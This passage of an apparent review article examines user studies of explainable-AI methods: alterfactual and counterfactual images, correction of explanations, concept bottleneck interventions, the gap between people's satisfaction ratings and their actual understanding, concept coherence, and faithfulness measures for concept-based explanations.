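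A further test shows that such pictures can mislead viewers when they fail. Mertes and colleagues trained a generator without the distance term on greyscale photographs of people wearing face masks correctly or incorrectly. The generated pictures left only the mask unchanged, which they take as a sign that everything else is irrelevant to the model. But the model, which had two possible answers, gave the same answer for just 48.9% of these pictures, so changing everything but the mask altered its answer about half the time. A viewer who saw only the pictures would have been confident, wrongly, that the rest of the image didn't matter to the model.

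### Boots and sneakers

In the user study, the researchers randomly assigned 131 participants, aged 18 to 29, to four conditions. One group saw only the original pictures, while the others also saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals or both. Participants moved a slider to turn the original into its altered version.

Participants first predicted the network's answer for eight pictures. The network had classified half of these wrongly, so anyone who named the shoe correctly would be right half the time. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether each of four features influenced the network. According to the researchers, the network used the presence of a shaft and of a raised heel, and ignored the width of the shaft and the shoe's colour and pattern. Finally, those who had seen explanations rated their satisfaction.

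| Comparison of prediction accuracy | Effect size d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations vs none | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Alterfactuals vs none | 0.79 | .002 |
| Both explanations vs counterfactuals | 0.69 | .006 |
| Alterfactuals vs counterfactuals | 0.51 | .042 |
| Counterfactuals vs none | 0.28 | .258 |
| Both explanations vs alterfactuals | 0.18 | .478 |

The effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Participants who saw alterfactuals, with or without counterfactuals, predicted the network's answers clearly better than those who saw no explanations. The advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is less certain, because its p-value of .042 is well above .0083, the usual limit of .05 divided by the six comparisons.

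The groups did not differ in their knowledge of the features (p = .455), even when the researchers analysed the ratings for used and unused features separately (p = .379). Satisfaction was also almost the same, at 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both.

Oddly, an explanation designed to show which features a model ignores improved people's predictions without improving their knowledge of those features. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, since even the group without explanations rated the features well. That general knowledge would not tell them when the network was about to go wrong, so explanations could still help them predict its mistakes.

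A simpler reason may be the design of the prediction task. Participants saw the explanation for the very picture whose answer they had to predict, and they knew that the network gave the alterfactual the same answer. The adversarial term had made each alterfactual look like a typical member of the class the network had chosen. If the network mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual should have looked like a boot, and participants could tell the answer from the picture. A counterfactual also reveals the answer, but it differs little from the original, and participants have to infer the opposite of the class it shows. In the husky and fox experiments, by contrast, people predicted answers for new pictures without explanations. Testing alterfactuals the same way would show whether people learn anything from them that they can apply to new pictures.

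An earlier study by the same group, from 2022, found the reverse pattern. Alterfactuals improved people's knowledge of the features but had no substantial effect on their predictions. The simulated AI in that study based its decisions on numerical descriptions in a fictional task, so participants could not know beforehand what mattered and had more to learn from the explanations. The researchers also knew for certain which features mattered, because they had written the rules. In the shoe study, they chose the four features from their experience with the network and from explanations such as LIME, and they caution that the choice may not be fully accurate. The 2022 result is therefore better evidence that people can learn from alterfactuals what a model ignores, although it involved numbers rather than pictures.

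Neither study tested whether people detect an irrelevant feature that a model uses. The shoe network used relevant features, shafts and heels. If it had used the background instead, an ideal alterfactual would have changed the shoe, and viewers would have had to notice that only the background stayed the same. The railway participants faced a similar task when the background was repeated, but the contrast would be stronger in an alterfactual because everything else in the picture changes as much as possible. Alterfactuals might also avoid the problem with the synthetic animals, where a slight change in the background led some people to think the network used it. In an alterfactual, a large change in a feature means that the model ignores it.

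### Correcting an explanation

In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to retrain it. For example, a radiologist might see that a model uses the edge of a scan and mark that region as irrelevant. The method depends on people noticing such faults reliably.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of good and bad explanations affects people's corrections. The 713 participants saw heavily blurred photographs in which a simulated AI had supposedly detected a face. A box marked the region the AI had supposedly used for its decision. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

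In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the AI's box was right in 60% of them. Most of the AI's mistakes came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, while a third group saw them spread evenly. The participants' own boxes covered about 76% of the face on average, whatever the order. They covered 88% in easy pictures and 62% in difficult ones, and 80% when the AI's box was right but 69% when it was wrong. People did not simply leave wrong boxes where they were. Their boxes overlapped with the AI's wrong boxes by 18%, compared with the 12.5% that would have remained if they had corrected every one perfectly, since half of the wrong boxes still covered a quarter of the face.

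The order of the AI's mistakes made one small difference that the researchers consider clear. When the box was wrong and the picture difficult, people who had seen most of the mistakes early overlapped with the AI by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Early mistakes seem to have made them slightly more sceptical. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions with a pretend update in between, and the AI's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

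Pesenti and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's correct answers first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, but those participants could not correct the system. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that correcting a model lowered people's trust in it, whatever the order of the sessions.

The 2025 results are reassuring about order, but they concern a fault that is easy to spot. The instructions told participants that the box should enclose the face, so they knew the relevant feature in advance and could check each picture on its own. If a model uses the background of a railway scene, each explanation may look acceptable on its own, and the fault may be visible only in what the explanations have in common. The researchers recommend further studies with concepts and example images.

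*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports two experiments with concept bottleneck models in which participants had the option of using sliders to change the model's estimate of each named concept. Of 12 dermatology experts who diagnosed skin conditions, 7 used the sliders at least once. Of 52 laypeople who could use them while playing blackjack, only 23 did. Those 52 people changed concepts in at most 60 of their 728 games, although many games contained nothing to correct.

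Players who intervened did so sensibly. When the model misread cards, they made about two changes per move throughout the experiment, while changes to correctly read cards became rarer over time. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate but generally did not improve the model's final answers, except for a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

They had done this by training it on cards in which the aces and sevens had a different design from the rest, then giving it cards with a uniform design. The model had presumably learned to recognise the aces and sevens partly by their design, an irrelevant feature. Players could correct the resulting mistakes one at a time, but they couldn't tell the model to ignore the design because the sliders covered only the value of the cards.

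## Whether people's ratings of explanations reflect what they have understood

In the black-border experiment, people judged the models most accurately with the explanations they found least clear. Clarity ratings alone would have ranked the most useful explanation last. Yet many papers on new explanation methods rely on participants' ratings of how satisfying, clear or helpful an explanation is, or on which of several explanations they prefer. For example, the advice to show at most 32 concepts is based mainly on preferences.

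Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people may ignore explanations they dislike. But they are evidence of understanding only if people who understand more also give higher ratings. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this by measuring both ratings and performance. They explained pension decisions in a table, a program that plays a video game, and the classification of curves, and none used concept images, so the size of their effects may not carry over to image classifiers.

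### Satisfaction and confidence

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but add no information. Participants chose the age at which people should start drawing their US Social Security pension to receive the most money in total. Starting later raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years of payments. A table listed each person's age, lifespan and basic pension amount.

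The 189 online participants were in three groups of 63. All practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group received no explanations. Another read placebic explanations, for instance that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The third read "actionable" explanations, for instance that the person would live long and should therefore file late to get higher monthly payments. All groups then completed ten test scenarios without explanations.

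In the test, participants were off by an average of 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.52 years after actionable ones. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .0025). It also earned significantly more bonus money for accuracy than the group without explanations, but its error was not significantly smaller than that group's (p = .073).

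Participants were about equally satisfied with the program that explained the answers, whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale narrowly supports this (p = .048). Satisfaction ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the explanations that taught people something.

However, this satisfaction score averaged ratings of three statements, and only one of them mentioned explanations. The other two asked whether participants had enjoyed the program and enjoyed working with it. When the researchers asked how much the explanations had helped, participants rated actionable ones slightly higher. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .091), but this doesn't rule out a real one. Asking specifically about the explanations might therefore reveal a difference in a larger sample.

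Some ratings did follow individual performance. Participants with smaller errors tended to say that the practice had prepared them well (r = −.39) and that the explanations had helped (r = −.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every choice. They may have judged the explanations to be good because their scores were good, and people who inspect a new model's concept images have no such scores.

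In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked people how confident they were in each answer. They trained several programs to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. In each of 16 questions, 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one program's behaviour and had to pick that program's goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

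Each participant saw four types of explanation: a video of what the program had done in a similar situation during training, a forecast of the program's expected rewards, a description of its next move, and a saliency map. The video was the most like an example-based explanation. In the table, "confident" and "unconfident" each combine two levels of a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Correct (%) | Correct when confident (%) | Correct when unconfident (%) | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
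|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0 | 56.8 | 37.8 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 3.01 |
| Next move in words | 28.7 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 3.23 |

The videos were the only explanations for which participants' confidence helped much to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that comparison includes just 37 unconfident answers. With the descriptions of the next move, participants were confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 61 of those 220 were right, compared with 55 expected from guessing. They also thought they understood these descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they were right little more than half as often. With the reward forecasts, participants' accuracy was second highest, but their self-rated understanding was lowest.

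The video result is encouraging for example-based explanations, but a video shows the behaviour itself, so a viewer can watch the program chase ghosts. With concept images, the viewer sees only what a model treats as similar and has to infer how this affects its decisions.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

People can also be satisfied with an inaccurate explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with a simulated AI that sorted jagged curves into two classes. A section covering 15% of each curve's length contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell about as much, so people could hardly find the decisive section without help.

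A heatmap highlighted part of the curve. For one group, it matched the decisive section. For the others, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that section. The 200 online participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves with feedback. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 new curves, again with heatmaps, and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

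| Overlap with the decisive section | People | Correct predictions (%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People were clearly less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made little difference, since most people's accuracy was already close to 50%.

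Self-rated understanding fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although nobody in these two groups predicted more than 75% of the answers and only six people named the right pattern.

Baer and colleagues also conclude that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct (r = .28 to .43, depending on the question), but the evidence for this is weaker. With 20 questions, the scores of people who only guess will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviations in the two lowest groups were 13.1 and 12.5, so most of the differences between these participants' scores were luck, and ratings can't be expected to correlate with luck. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied more, and most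 ratings were nearly unrelated to accuracy there too. But with about 50 people per group, even correlations of .35 and .05 would not differ significantly.

The study also shows that predicting a model's answers and naming the features it uses are partly different abilities. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 named the peaks and valleys, while 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have recognised the pattern without finding words for it. Only asking people to name the features would have underestimated what they could do, while only testing their predictions would have missed that many could not say what the AI used.

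### One overall impression

When people rate several qualities of an explanation, they often give similar answers to every question. In the experiment with curves, people gave five ratings, including understanding, detail and completeness. These ratings correlated with one another at .65 to .83, but with accuracy at no more than .24.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for counterfactual explanations of models that classify rows of a table. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. The 167 participants each rated 12 of 85 explanations, judging whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. A single dimension accounted for 74% of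 the variation in these ratings, even though the accuracy question was about the model and the others were about the explanation. The railway ratings likewise combined people's agreement with the verdict and their opinions of the concept images.

Liedeker and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether automatic measures could predict people's ratings. They calculated seven measures, such as how many features an explanation changed and how much it changed them. Across all 85 explanations, only one measure, the "trust score", correlated significantly with the average rating (r = .31). It compares how close the altered case is to typical members of its new class and to those of other classes, and does not measure people's trust. The other six correlations were below .1, and combining several measures did not reliably improve the predictions.

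The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, while for obesity, several measures correlated positively with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not report reversing this scale. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that people liked larger changes. The analysis also included 126 correlations, so about six would be significant by chance if none of the relationships existed, and each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations.

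Liedeker and colleagues recommend developing automatic measures that agree better with human judgments. Such measures would help predict which explanations people like, but the study did not test whether the participants understood the models. If satisfaction does not distinguish useful explanations from placebic ones, a measure that predicted satisfaction perfectly would not distinguish them either.

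### Coherent concept images

Developers of concept-based methods usually test something more specific than whether people are satisfied. Often they test coherence, meaning whether people see the images for one concept as similar to each other and different from the images for other concepts. The odd-crop-out test for CRAFT was one example. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) combined several such tests to evaluate a new method, HU-MCD. HU-MCD uses a separate network, Segment Anything, to divide pictures into objects and parts, then groups the segments that produce similar activations in the classifier.

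The 41 online participants each completed 15 tasks. They saw a picture with one highlighted region and five sets of concept images from the same category, and had to find the set that the region belonged to. They also marked which sets were recognisable and labelled each of those in one or two words. The researchers converted the labels into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar the vectors were. If a concept is clear, people should choose similar labels for it and different labels for other concepts.

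| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right set | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Sets marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Similarity of labels for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of labels for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The results for MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends, show why one question is not enough. Participants recognised half of MCD's sets but often could not match a region to the right set, because the sets for a category looked too much alike.

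The matching percentages are hard to compare with chance. Participants could choose up to three of the five sets, and Grobrügge and colleagues do not explain how they scored answers with more than one choice. They also excluded anyone who scored below 20%. Still, HU-MCD's lead over the other two methods is large.

These tests show that people can recognise the concepts, but not that they understand the classifier. A participant can match a frog's eye to other frogs' eyes without knowing whether the classifier needs eyes to recognise a frog. Some of the concepts' coherence may not come from the classifier. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute HU-MCD's clearer concepts to Segment Anything, which learned from outlines annotated by people, so its segments partly reflect how people divide up a scene. In a railway picture, Segment Anything might separate the person from the tracks and so remove the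 relevant feature, the distance between them.

Coherent images can still help people find a flaw. One of HU-MCD's concepts for the category "tailed frog" showed human hands, presumably because people often hold these frogs for a photograph. A viewer can easily recognise and name the hands and see that they are not part of a frog. But participants were not asked whether the concepts were relevant, so images of hands could contribute as much to the method's score as images of frogs' eyes.

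### Why coherence can favour a model that is too specific

Concept images look alike if the method has found a clear concept, but also if the model responds only to a narrow range of cases. The following calculation illustrates this with the four features from the second railway experiment: distance, direction, action and background. Suppose an ideal method retains every feature the model uses, and any other feature matches between two concept images with a probability of 1/4. If coherence is the average share of features that two concept images have in common, a model that uses k features has a coherence of

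(k + (4 − k) × 1/4) / 4.

| Features the model uses | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Only the distance | 0.44 |
| Only the background (shortcut) | 0.44 |
| Distance, direction and action | 0.81 |
| All four (overfitting) | 1.00 |

The overfitting model gets the highest score because every additional feature, relevant or not, makes the images more alike. The shortcut model scores the same as a model that uses only the distance. Asking people to rate the model might not correct this, since the participants in the railway study did not penalise repeated backgrounds.

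Researchers mostly use coherence to compare methods on the same model, as Grobrügge and colleagues did. This creates another risk, because a method can raise its score by showing only the images that most resemble one another. For example, five neighbouring frames of one video are highly coherent but can make a model look more specific than it is. A more varied selection would represent the model better but get a lower score.

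Low coherence is no better as a goal, because varied images may mean that the model ignores something relevant or that the method has mixed up several concepts. To distinguish these cases, raters would have to say what varies between the images and whether the model should ignore it.

### Misread explanations and misreported models

People can draw the wrong conclusion about a model because they misread a faithful explanation or because the explanation is unfaithful. For example, if a frog classifier relies on hands in the photos, the concept images may show hands that the viewer overlooks. A clearer display or some training might help with that. Neither would help if the images left out the hands, because even a perfect viewer could not tell from them that the classifier relies on hands.

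Baer and colleagues could tell these failures apart because they had made the heatmaps themselves. At 100% overlap the heatmap was in the right place, apart from some added noise, but 28 of the 51 participants still predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Most of these errors must have come from how people read the curves and heatmaps. The additional errors at 70% and 55% overlap came from the shifted heatmaps.

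With a real method, nobody knows in advance how faithful an explanation is. In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, proposed a test for explanations of a network's last layer. If the explanation captures what the network does there, it should be possible to calculate the network's output from it. For each category i, they calculate the score

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ,

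where pᵢₖ is how strongly the image expresses concept k and αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept for the category. They convert the scores into probabilities and compare them with the network's own. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives an error between 0, when the probabilities are identical, and 1, when they do not overlap at all.

To check this measure, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, consisting of the network's own weights, and made it progressively worse. The error rose from 0 to 0.862 when they replaced the importances with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they also replaced the concepts. An older measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because they are not part of its calculation. One version of another measure uses an extra network, trained to connect the concepts with the output. This version reproduced the original network's top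 answer in 97.6% of cases with a completely random explanation but in only 9.0% with the perfect one. The extra network could apparently make up for a meaningless explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs of objects, with five concepts per category. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195. HU-MCD had an error of 0.384, MCD 0.426 and CRAFT 0.878. People had matched HU-MCD's concepts best in the 2025 study, but those concepts assigned about 38% of the probability to the wrong categories. CRAFT did badly here, although its explanations had helped people predict the husky classifier's answers.

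These results are compatible because the measure covers all categories, not only the one the network chose. HU-MCD reproduced the network's top answer in 99.7% of cases and CRAFT in 90.6%. Most of the methods look for a category's concepts only in images of that category, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this is why they fail on other images. The explanation may be better than its error suggests for a viewer who wants to know why the network recognised a frog. But a viewer who suspects a shortcut also needs to know how the concept affects the network's answers on images of other categories, such as whether hands would make it mistake a fish for a frog.

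A low error would not guarantee that viewers get the right impression either, because the measure uses the directions and their importances, not the images that people see. A direction could reproduce the output perfectly while its five example images share a background by coincidence. Kumar and Ahuja did not test explanations with people, and recommend assessing separately whether people can understand them.

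### How much depends on the task

Even objective tests of the same kind of explanation can produce different results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review published before Müller's railway experiments, covers 68 studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. It includes only measures of performance because satisfaction and performance often differ. Of the 47 studies that also tested people without explanations, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm. These add up to more than 100% because a study could find different effects in different conditions.

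Individual studies most often reported that results depended on the explanation method. Counting these reports makes the method look more important than it is, because most studies compared several methods but few compared several tasks. Müller compared results across studies and found that the task mattered a great deal. Saliency maps were more often useful when people were trying to understand an AI than when they were classifying images themselves. The maps tended to help with tasks about the AI when the AI's answer was wrong, and with tasks about the images when its answer was right.

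The same instruction can involve different mental tasks. Müller cites experiments by Colin and colleagues in which people always had to predict a model's answers, but saliency maps helped only with huskies and leaves, not with foxes.

Müller found the most consistent benefits for detecting biases and other faults. She cites eight publications for this, two of which rely on AI developers' accounts of their work. The other six contain the original husky study, the black-border experiment, the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, and the prediction experiments by Colin and colleagues and Fel and colleagues. The last two appear to share their data on saliency maps, so they are not independent. Saliency maps did only modestly better than chance in the black-border experiment, and Adebayo and colleagues considered them of limited value. The evidence for this benefit is therefore weaker than one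 would expect from eight publications.

How useful an explanation appears also depends on what it is compared with. The studies that found saliency maps helpful for classifying everyday objects had compared them with random guessing or randomly selected image regions, which are easy to beat. Saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other types of explanation. This may partly reflect who ran the comparisons, because about half of all the publications reported user studies done to evaluate a new technical method.
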